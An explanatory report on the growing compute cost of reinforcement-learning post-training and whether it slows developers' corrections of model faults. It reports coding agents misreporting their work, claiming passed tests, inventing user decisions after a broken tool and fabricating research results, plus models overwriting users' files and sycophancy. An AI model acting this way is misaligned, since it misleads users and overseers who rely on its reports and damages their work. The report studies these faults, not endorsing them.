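# Rising compute costs of post-training and how often AI models are corrected

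## How models are trained, and why the cost of training could delay fixes

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large language models in stages and continue to find faults in them after release. For example, some coding agents, models that write and run software on a user's behalf, misreport their own work, such as by saying that all tests pass when they ran none. A developer that finds this fault can retrain the model now, or leave it in service and build the fix into the next model. Retraining takes computing time, and since late 2024 one part of training, reinforcement learning (RL), has grown from a small addition into a large expense. If correcting a model means paying that expense again, developers may save up fixes and ship them in fewer, larger releases.

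Misreporting of this kind turns up in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset, SWE-chat. In one example, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product and record the answers. Its question tool was broken and returned an empty reply all sixteen times. Each time, the agent made up a choice, and it then saved the invented decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

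OpenAI had a similar problem in the summer of 2026 with its model GPT-5.6 Sol. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from its own employees' work, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, and OpenAI's examples included making up research results, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI advised users to supervise the agent. Eight weeks after releasing the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI released the one for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI ran that comparison without the instruction against deception that it adds in its own products, so the figure reflects each model's training and probably overstates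 what users encountered.

### The stages of training

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model's weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers call all later training post-training. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the term to OpenAI, which first made it prominent with GPT-4 in 2023.

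Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses, typically in one or two passes over the data. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and some basic skills.

Preference training deals with qualities that have no single right answer, such as whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear. People, or another model, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those choices. The language model then answers fresh prompts, and the developer adjusts its weights toward the responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the quantity that this training maximizes.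 In words, it is:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The developer sets β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to where it started but limits how much it can change to increase its reward. If β is too small, the model can drift into responses that score well with the reward model but are no better for the user. Correcting a model by further training involves much the same trade-off, since a small change may leave the fault in place and a large one may disrupt behavior that was fine.

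The stage that has grown most is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage, a program can replace the reward model. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of the prime numbers below 20. The model lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, adds them one at a time, and puts 77 in a box. Everything from the prompt to the boxed number is one rollout, a complete attempt at the task. The program extracts the boxed number, compares it with the correct answer, and returns a reward of 1 if they match or 0 if they don't.

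Suppose the model makes eight attempts at this question and five of them reach 77. The developer adjusts the weights to make the five successful attempts more probable, then repeats the cycle with new attempts, often at the same questions. If all eight attempts had succeeded, or all eight had failed, the scores would not have shown how to adjust the weights. Lambert notes in *Lecture 5* that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 discard such groups and generate others. This kind of reinforcement learning can go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times.

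For programming tasks, unit tests check the model's code. For example, a function that should return Fibonacci numbers is run on a few inputs with known outputs, and the model is rewarded if every output matches. The tests check only the code, so an agent that passes them and then describes its work falsely loses no reward unless the developer also scores the description. Many developers now combine several kinds of score in one run, including scores from another model that applies a written rubric, so preference training and training on checkable tasks are less distinct in practice than in textbooks. The term RL post-training covers both, whenever the model produces attempts and the scores change its weights.

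The balance among these stages has shifted considerably since 2022, when OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern with three short stages. Lambert describes these as fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, a reward model built from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert helped to write, used about a million examples for fine-tuning and a million preference pairs, but only a small run of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with about 10,000 prompts. Large-scale reinforcement learning became central with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in January 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on more than 100,000 samples of reasoning and ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the scores levelled off. It then used the resulting model to produce about 800,000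 examples for another round of fine-tuning, and finished with more reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and merging them into one, while the compute used for reinforcement learning kept growing.

### Units of compute, and saved copies

The number of prompts is a poor guide to the cost of training, because one prompt can lead to thousands of rollouts and a rollout can be short or very long. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Developers pay for compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one processor in use for one hour. The number of FLOP equals the GPU-hours multiplied by 3,600 seconds per hour, the processor's peak speed, and its utilization, which is the share of that peak the work achieves. A processor that can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 30% of its peak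 performs about 10^18 FLOP in an hour. If utilization falls to 15%, the same FLOP take twice as many GPU-hours and cost twice as much.

The final training run for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a fairly small open model, used 220 GPUs for nearly four weeks, or a little under 148,000 GPU-hours, according to Lambert. Testing can take more. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's older A100 chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards across many different requests (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The two totals count different processors and involve very different models, so their ratio means little, but a developer that retrains a model also has to test it again, which takes a lot of compute for frontier models.

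During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights from which training can resume. A developer that finds a fault in the last stage can therefore redo that stage from the checkpoint saved before it, without repeating pretraining.

### What counts as a deep correction

A deep correction is a change to the model's weights meant to remove a behavioral fault across situations, including ones the developer never tested. OpenAI made such a change in GPT-5.6. Its earlier models tended to overwrite users' files, which OpenAI limited with extra cautionary prompting, and it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without that prompting. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a measure that also counted finishing the task. A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the model's standing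 instructions, put filters around it, or return to an older version. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* recounts how OpenAI returned to an older version after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

A less serious fault shows how the choice between these remedies can arise. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which the company investigated in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. A reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage that personality had favored responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, but the habit rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the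 fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and described how rewarded outputs can become training examples that strengthen the habit in a loop.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it also mentioned goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. Using an instruction instead of retraining GPT-5.5 is roughly what one would expect if retraining is expensive, but this is weak evidence. Mentioning goblins does little harm, and an instruction was enough to contain it. A company that tolerates a verbal tic for one model generation might act much faster if a model falsely reported test results.

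The case shows why the size of a deep correction is hard to know in advance. A developer might manage with an incremental correction, which is further training from the current checkpoint without repeating earlier stages. If the fault has entered the data for several stages, the developer may instead need a rerun, which repeats RL post-training from an earlier checkpoint or from a newly pretrained model. The costs of the two can differ enormously.

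### The argument in three premises

The case for expecting slower fixes has three premises:

1. RL post-training now takes much of the compute that developers use.
2. A deep correction requires repeating much of that training.
3. When corrections cost more, developers make them less often.

The argument depends on all three, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true. Even if all three were false, fixes could still be slow, because safety testing alone might be expensive enough to make developers wait.

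Whether RL takes much of the compute depends on what is counted. In a chart that Lambert reproduces, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. These shares could mislead because they may include experiments, abandoned runs and the production of training data, none of which a developer necessarily has to repeat to correct a finished model. A breakdown that separates the final training run, which produces the released model, from all other compute use would settle the question.

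Even if RL dominates the budget, corrections could still be cheap if a short stretch of further training removes a fault for good. Settling this requires technical evidence, namely descriptions of which parts of training developers repeated to fix a fault, and experiments that correct a model from its current checkpoint and then test for the fault in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's accounts from 2026 point both ways. It credits Astra's better behavior to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and changing a finished model's pretraining data means returning to a much earlier stage of training. But OpenAI does not break down which changes reduced the misreporting, and the cheapest of them may account for most of the improvement. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused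 internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in new ways, then improved the model's alignment and restored limited access. The company added monitoring and new user controls at the same time, so the episode does not show how much the retraining achieved by itself.

Even if every correction required a full rerun, higher costs might not delay fixes, because the delay also depends on how companies behave. Budgets may grow as fast as costs. A fault that drives away customers may be worth fixing at almost any price. And if the next model is only eight weeks away, holding a fix for it adds little delay. Testing the link between cost and delay requires comparing release dates with the rise in RL compute, and checking what each release changed and for whom. For example, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT on August 6, 2026, four weeks after the original system card.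 A list of major model names would miss that update. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), people using the model in Codex stayed on the July version. They were the users most exposed to an agent that misreports its coding work.

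## Measuring how much compute goes to post-training

Published figures for the size of reinforcement learning (RL) relative to pretraining range from less than 0.01% to more than 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what each figure counts, though developers also train differently. Comparing two figures requires checking the numerator, denominator and unit of each. The numerator can be RL alone or all of post-training, which also includes supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The denominator can be the final training run, all the compute a company uses for research and development, or all its compute, including what it uses to serve customers. The unit can be FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars.

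### A small developer's ledger

The Indian company Gnani.AI has published enough detail to apply these choices to a real model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company adapted a small open model from Nvidia to eight Indian languages. Continued pretraining on English and Indian-language text took about 35,100 GPU-hours. Supervised fine-tuning took about 17,200 more, and the RL run that produced the released model took 763. RL therefore accounts for 1.4% of these GPU-hours, and post-training as a whole for 34%.

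Both percentages depend on where the ledger begins, and it omits Nvidia's pretraining of the model that Gnani started from. Gnani's first and largest phase of continued pretraining covered 974 billion tokens in about 25,100 GPU-hours, or roughly 26,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. If, for illustration, Nvidia used 20 trillion tokens at the same rate, its pretraining would add over 500,000 GPU-hours to the denominator.

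| Numerator | Gnani's own training | With 20 trillion tokens of earlier pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| RL only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| All post-training | 34% | 3% |

The four answers for the same model therefore differ by a factor of about 250, even though they all use the same unit and leave out experiments.

Raj and colleagues' ledger excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches, including one that corrected a fault. The released RL run improved the model's mathematics and science but did not reward it for answering in the right language. On a test of extracting answers from Indian-language passages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The team then ran RL separately from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, with an added reward for answering in the right language, and the fault went away. They did not release that version, so the ledger omits the run that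 fixed the fault, though it includes the run that caused it.

The rows are not perfectly comparable with each other either. For the last phase of pretraining, on very long documents, the ledger counts all the time Gnani had the cluster, including startup and recovery from failures. Such differences matter little here, where the figure for fine-tuning is 22 times the figure for RL, but they could matter a lot at a company where pretraining and RL are close to equal.

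### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into GPU-hours and multiply by a rental price:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

In a hypothetical final training run of 10^26 FLOP, pretraining and RL each use half the compute. The even split is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. The processor's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H800, and an hour on it costs $2. Utilization is 30% for pretraining and 10% for RL, which runs less efficiently because the model spends much of the time writing its attempts one token at a time.

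- Pretraining: 5 × 10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.30 × 3,600) ≈ 47 million GPU-hours, or about $94 million.
- RL: 5 × 10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.10 × 3,600) ≈ 140 million GPU-hours, or about $281 million.

RL takes half of the FLOP and three quarters of the bill. If both stages use the same processors, the peak speed and the hourly price affect the total of $375 million but not RL's share of it. For a given split of FLOP, that share depends only on the ratio between the two stages' utilizations. When RL's utilization is a third of the other stage's, RL accounts for 25% of the bill at 10% of the FLOP, and half of the bill at 25% of the FLOP.

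RL utilization is the least certain input. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The RL half of the example costs $140 million at 20% utilization, $562 million at 5%, and $2.8 billion at 1%. Denain and Wu's range for pretraining, 15% to 35%, is proportionally narrower, and Raj and colleagues measured 31% to 33% during fine-tuning, a similar kind of workload. If pretraining ran at 15% and RL at 20%, RL would be 43% of the total cost. So three quarters is a reasonable central figure for an even split, but RL's share could be under half for a developer with an unusually efficient RL system.

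The dollar totals are even rougher. Leading developers train on newer chips, which have higher peak speeds and rental prices, and some use chips they designed themselves or have long contracts at unpublished prices. Denain and Wu allow for prices from $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. For a MiniMax model trained in lower-precision, 8-bit arithmetic, they also raise the assumed peak speed by about half, which lowers the estimated cost of the same number of FLOP by a third.

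Compute costs also exclude payments to the people who write tasks, grade answers and demonstrate good work. According to ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, high-quality human data is the main marginal cost of training a frontier model. If that is right, post-training accounts for a larger share of spending than of compute, since most of that data is used there. But this report is about compute, and a developer repeating an RL run can usually reuse the tasks it has already bought.

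### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI gave the first public sign of how fast RL compute was growing when it presented o3, the successor to o1. It showed a graph of scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute, in which the final version of o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. OpenAI did not say what the compute axis counted, but the research institute Epoch AI argues that it was almost certainly RL alone. The earliest version of o1 on the graph already scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if that compute included pretraining.

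OpenAI published no starting point for the tenfold increase, so the increase alone is not enough to work out RL's share of compute. If RL for o1 used 5% as much compute as pretraining, that increase would bring o3 to 50%, but if it used 0.5%, o3 would still be at 5%. In a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the starting point was low. He wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

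DeepSeek's R1, released the same month, is the best-documented case from that period. Epoch AI estimated that its RL used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, some 20% of what DeepSeek had spent on pretraining the base model, V3. In September 2025, DeepSeek published its own count in *Nature*: 147,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Pretraining V3 had taken about 2.66 million GPU-hours on the same chips, so the actual figure was 5.5% of pretraining, little more than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate.

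DeepSeek's count has three parts. About 101,000 of the GPU-hours went to R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by RL alone and then used to seed R1's reasoning. Another 5,000 went to producing fine-tuning data, and 41,000 went to R1 itself. Counting only R1 gives 1.5% of pretraining. An estimate of what it took to make R1 should probably include all three, since R1's training drew on the other two.

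The estimate was also too high in FLOP. Even at peak 16-bit speed, which no real workload achieves, 147,000 GPU-hours on these chips yield only 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP. At 10% utilization they yield about 5 × 10^22, under 2% of V3's 3 × 10^24. Epoch AI had warned that the estimate involved many uncertainties. An outsider who has to guess the number and length of rollouts can easily be off by this much, and most figures for closed models are based on even less information.

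Two other models from 2025 show how much RL's share of compute depends on the base model. Nvidia used 140,000 GPU-hours on RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, nearly the same as DeepSeek's total for R1, on chips with the same peak speed. But Epoch AI estimates that this was less than 1% of pretraining compute, because Nvidia had started from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took about 13 times as many FLOP as V3's. Microsoft's RL for Phi-4-reasoning took less than 0.01% of the compute used to train its base model. Both developers had first fine-tuned their models on examples of reasoning, many of them written by other companies' reasoning models. DeepSeek and OpenAI therefore did some of the RL that contributed to these two models, and neither ratio includes it.

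In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as generally small, especially compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 and said that it had run RL at pretraining scale on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. A chart at the launch showed the two stages as about equal, but xAI gave no figures for FLOP or GPU-hours, so it is unclear which the chart compared. By the conversion above, if the stages used equal FLOP, RL took about three times as many GPU-hours as pretraining. If they used equal GPU-hours, RL did only about a third as much arithmetic.

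DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2, from December 2025, put the compute budget for post-training at over 10% of the cost of pretraining. This figure is a lower bound, and its numerator is broader than Grok 4's. Compared with the 5.5% for R1, it still suggests that DeepSeek roughly doubled the ratio in a year. Tenfold growth every few months would have taken post-training compute far past pretraining compute. By contrast, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article from a marketing agency, Cursor disclosed that it had spent more compute on RL for Composer 1.5, a 2026 coding model, than had gone into pretraining the base model. The agency also reports that this was a twentyfold increase in RL on the same base.

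These disclosures show that RL can use as much compute as pretraining the model it starts from, or more, but in late 2025 at least one strong developer still reported a much lower ratio of RL to pretraining compute. They don't support a single growth rate for the industry.

### When several models share one pretraining run

The ratios above divide by all the compute used in one pretraining run, but developers often build several releases on the same base. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its models improved only through post-training and more RL compute.

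Pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 fit this account for the first two. The loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. As Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), it does not depend on the RL stage. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3. Across these three models, the score on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 127 to 142.5 and then to 149. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses while their scores rose. Equal losses show that most of the improvement came after pretraining, though they don't prove that the models share a base.

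When several releases share a base model, RL's share of training compute depends heavily on how the base is counted. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to train a base model, then builds three releases on it, using 50 units of RL for each. If the whole base is counted toward each release, RL is a third of each release's total. If the base is counted once across all three, RL is 150 units out of 250, or 60%. When the developer is deciding whether to make the third release, the base is already trained, so RL is all of the additional training compute that release would need.

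The last way of counting is often the most useful for judging whether corrections have become expensive. A developer that can fix a fault in post-training does not pay for pretraining again, so the relevant figure is the absolute cost of the training it has to repeat. A ratio to pretraining only helps in working out that figure.

### Reconciling the 55% estimate with runs under 10^26 FLOP

SemiAnalysis's estimate, which has the widest scope, puts post-training and RL at 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in the last quarter of 2026, up from 5% in the first quarter of 2024. Pretraining falls from 67% to 7% over the same period in the chart that Lambert reproduces. The figures for the later quarters are projections or estimates, and neither company has confirmed them.

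The two categories add up to 72% at the start and 62% at the end. Lambert took the chart from an article on the website OfficeChai whose headline describes inference's share as steady, so the remainder is presumably mostly inference, the work of running finished models for users. The chart's percentages would then be shares of all company compute. As a share of the two categories alone, post-training rises from 7% to 89%, so its final share could be quoted as 55% or 89% depending on whether inference is included.

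Anthropic's disclosures from December 2026 seem to suggest the opposite. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new records. At the prices in the example above, a run of that size costs a few hundred million dollars. This looks small for companies that supposedly devote more than half of their vast compute supply to post-training.

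According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified on Twitter that Kaplan's figure includes post-training and RL. This is a second-hand report of a short message. If it is correct, the explanation is not that Kaplan left RL out, though 机器之心 could give that impression by listing RL with experiments and synthetic data among the things that still need enormous amounts of compute. The figure would then also be an upper limit on the RL compute in most of these models. Using the entire 10^26 FLOP for RL at 10% utilization would have cost about $562 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

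Most of the gap disappears when we separate final training runs from the rest of model development. Denain and Wu compared the two for three companies. Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6%. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the models each company released, matching each period's spending to the models released a quarter later. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and unreleased models.

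These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Removing the Hailuo models from the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on those models. The shares are also based on spending, and experiments tend to use processors less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs would account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP.

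These ratios give a rough idea of what the 55% in the SemiAnalysis chart contains. If the 62% for pretraining and post-training covers all research and development, and final runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of it, final runs would use between 6% and 14% of all company compute. If RL makes up three quarters of a final run, as in the example with an even split, RL in final runs would use between 4% and 11% of company compute. The remaining 44 to 51 points of the 55 would be experiments, synthetic data and abandoned runs connected with post-training.

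This calculation applies ratios from 2024 and 2025, two of them from companies far smaller than Anthropic, to late 2026. Frontier developers' ratios may have risen or fallen since then. Epoch AI, explaining why OpenAI did not just apply more post-training to its large GPT-4.5 model, notes that scaling up post-training takes a lot of testing and experimentation, especially on bigger and newer models. That would lower the share of research compute that goes to final runs. A company that has already worked out a reliable recipe, however, can use less compute on experiments, which would raise the share. Still, the 55% could describe final runs only if they made up most of research compute, and they fall far short of that at all three companies.

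The 10^26 figure covers only "most" of the released models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, as the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN. Nesov guesses that the original Fable 5 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The figure also excludes unreleased models, and 机器之心 counts three in Anthropic's data for August, September and November 2026. Anthropic has not published the split between pretraining and RL either, so RL could account for a tenth of the compute of a 9 × 10^25 FLOP model or most of it.

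A company can therefore devote more than half of its compute to post-training while the RL in any one released model costs a few hundred million dollars or less. The first premise of the argument is that RL post-training takes much of the compute developers use. The evidence for this is fairly good for companies as a whole, but much weaker for the final run of a frontier model, which is the part a developer might have to repeat.

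### Common errors

The largest mistakes come from treating a company-wide share as the cost of one model. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July through September 2026. Multiplying that by 55% gives $5.5 billion, about 20 times the cost of RL in the worked example. Someone who mistook the $5.5 billion for the cost of retraining Claude would expect Anthropic to retrain it very rarely.

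A ratio to pretraining is also easy to confuse with a share of the combined total. If RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested, it is 100% of pretraining but 50% of the two combined. The difference is small at low values, since 10% of pretraining is about 9% of the combined total. It grows at higher values, and RL that uses three times as much compute as pretraining is 300% by the first measure and 75% by the second.

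Spending on pretraining can grow even as its share of compute falls. You estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, total spending would have grown by a factor of 20 to 45 over the eleven quarters of the SemiAnalysis chart. Pretraining's share shrank by a factor of about ten over the same period, so spending on it would still have at least doubled. Progress in pretraining has not slowed either. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

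Small developers' figures can mislead in the opposite direction. At $2 per GPU-hour, Gnani's released RL run cost about $1,500, while the RL in the 10^26 FLOP example costs more than 180,000 times as much. Gnani's ledger is good evidence that a useful RL run can be cheap on a small model that another company has already pretrained. But we can infer very little from it about the cost of repeating RL on a model like Claude or GPT-6, which is far larger and can take hours to complete a single rollout.

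## Why reinforcement learning is expensive, and whether its share will keep rising

In the earlier cost example, RL made up half of the FLOP but three quarters of the cost, because it uses processors less efficiently than pretraining. Most of that inefficiency comes from generating rollouts. In the largest RL job described in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its first in-house reasoning model, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips (84%) generated rollouts and the other 768 updated the weights.

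### From a task to a weight update

A training step in Microsoft's system begins when a program picks a task, such as a reported bug in a software project, and requests 16 attempts at it, called rollouts. For each rollout, a group of chips running a copy of the model generates text until the model calls a tool, for example to run a shell command. A sandbox, an isolated container with its own copy of the project, runs the command and returns the output. The model continues until it stops calling tools or reaches a limit. A grader then runs the project's tests in the same container. Grading uses more compute when another language model does it, which is common for qualities such as helpfulness.

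If between 5% and 80% of the 16 attempts succeed, the system generates 128 more. Otherwise it drops the task, and those 16 rollouts teach the model nothing. A second filter removes full groups in which nearly every attempt succeeded or nearly every attempt failed. The system then converts each remaining rollout's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

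Suppose five of eight attempts at a sum are correct, as in the earlier prime-number example. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The learner raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. After five adjustments, it sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts.

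### Why generation leaves processors underused

To generate a token, a processor reads the model's weights from memory and performs about two operations with each. For a model with 8 billion two-byte weights on the H800 chip from the earlier cost example, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, because the chip's memory delivers about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. The arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip working on a single rollout would therefore do arithmetic about 0.3% of the time, and it cannot start the next token early because each token depends on the one before it.

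In pretraining, and when the learner trains on finished rollouts, the text already exists, so a processor can work on thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. During generation, developers get part of this benefit by running many rollouts at once, but each rollout needs its own cache of intermediate results for all its earlier tokens, and the caches fill the memory. Yao and He (2026), in *FlashNext-RL*, tested this on a coding model with 125 billion parameters, of which about 6 billion are active for any one token. In one setup, each processor generated 1,091 tokens per second with 26 simultaneous rollouts but only 788 with 35, probably because cache space was running short.

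In the live training run, each processor generating rollouts produced about 710 tokens per second. In a test on recorded rollouts, each processor updating the weights could handle 4,438 tokens per second. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so each processor updating the weights did roughly 19 times as much arithmetic per second as each one generating rollouts. This leaves out the work of reading prompts and tool output during generation, so the true gap is somewhat smaller.

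Tools and graders take up a fairly small share of rollout time in *SWE-MILE* (2026), a study of RL for software engineering. In an average rollout, the model spent about 327 seconds generating text, or about 85% of the total. The rest went to about 47 tool calls of roughly one second each and a final check that took 9 seconds. Small delays still add up over a long run. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares sandbox systems that differ by 19 seconds per rollout, or about 5,300 hours over a million rollouts. These are rollout-worker hours, which cost much less than GPU-hours unless GPUs are waiting for the workers.

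Waiting is a larger problem when rollouts differ in length, because in synchronous training the learner starts only when the last rollout in the batch has finished. *Heddle* (2026) reports that the slowest rollout of a coding agent took more than four times as long as the median. In traces from *BatchGen* (2026), the last few sequences accounted for 30% to 80% of rollout time, while most of the processors were idle.

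Asynchronous training removes much of the waiting by letting the learner train on whichever rollouts are ready. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), this cut the average step on machine-learning engineering tasks from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes. However, a long rollout may come from an outdated version of the model. Microsoft AI discards rollouts that are more than eight weight transfers old. The longest rollouts are the most likely to become outdated, and they typically come from the hardest problems.

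Estimates of how much of a training step goes to generation vary widely. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% on ordinary requests and 58% after lengthening the responses to imitate extended reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% for rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens, and *APRIL* (2025) reports more than 90%. The models, response lengths and software all differ, so these figures do not show a trend over time.

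### A short mathematics task and a long coding task

Two published setups show how much the type of task matters. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on mathematics, with 48 problems per update and 16 attempts at each. Yao and He trained a model to fix software and aimed for 1,024 usable rollouts per update.

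| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per update | 768 | 1,024 |
| Most tokens per rollout | 14,336 | 131,072 |
| Most tokens per update | 11 million | 134 million |

The maximum for coding is twelve times the maximum for mathematics, but it includes files and command output that the model only reads. The speed of the run gives a better estimate of how much the model writes. Yao and He's system generated 17,100 tokens per second and took 22.4 minutes per update, or about 23 million generated tokens per update and 22,000 per usable rollout. If the average mathematics attempt ran to 5,000 tokens (an assumption, since many attempts finish well before the limit), the mathematics update would need 3.8 million tokens, about a sixth as many. Each coding update occupied 32 GPUs for 22.4 minutes, or about 12 GPU-hours, and a full run can take thousands of updates.

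Tasks that last an hour or more use even more tokens. The training tasks in *Avalon-M1* (2026) include building a chess engine and a database in the programming language Rust, and the paper converts tokens into working time at 19 tokens per second. At that rate, an hour of uninterrupted writing is about 68,000 tokens, and 1,024 such rollouts total 70 million, three times Yao and He's total.

Each token also takes more processor time as rollouts get longer. A group of four processors in Yao and He's system can cache about 5.6 million tokens, enough for roughly 390 rollouts of 14,336 tokens but only 42 of 131,072. With fewer rollouts running at once, the processors produce fewer tokens each time they read the model's weights. Delays also grow. *LEGO-RL* (2026), another study of coding agents, found 31 stalls in a synchronous run, with a median length of 38.7 minutes and a maximum of 135.9.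 After an hour-long rollout, the learner may still have only one score for adjusting every token in it.

### The ceiling on a single run

A developer deciding how long to continue an RL run needs to know what more compute would add. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, including one run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems held out of the training data. It followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

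R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

- C is the compute used so far, and R_C is the pass rate at that point.
- R_0 is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

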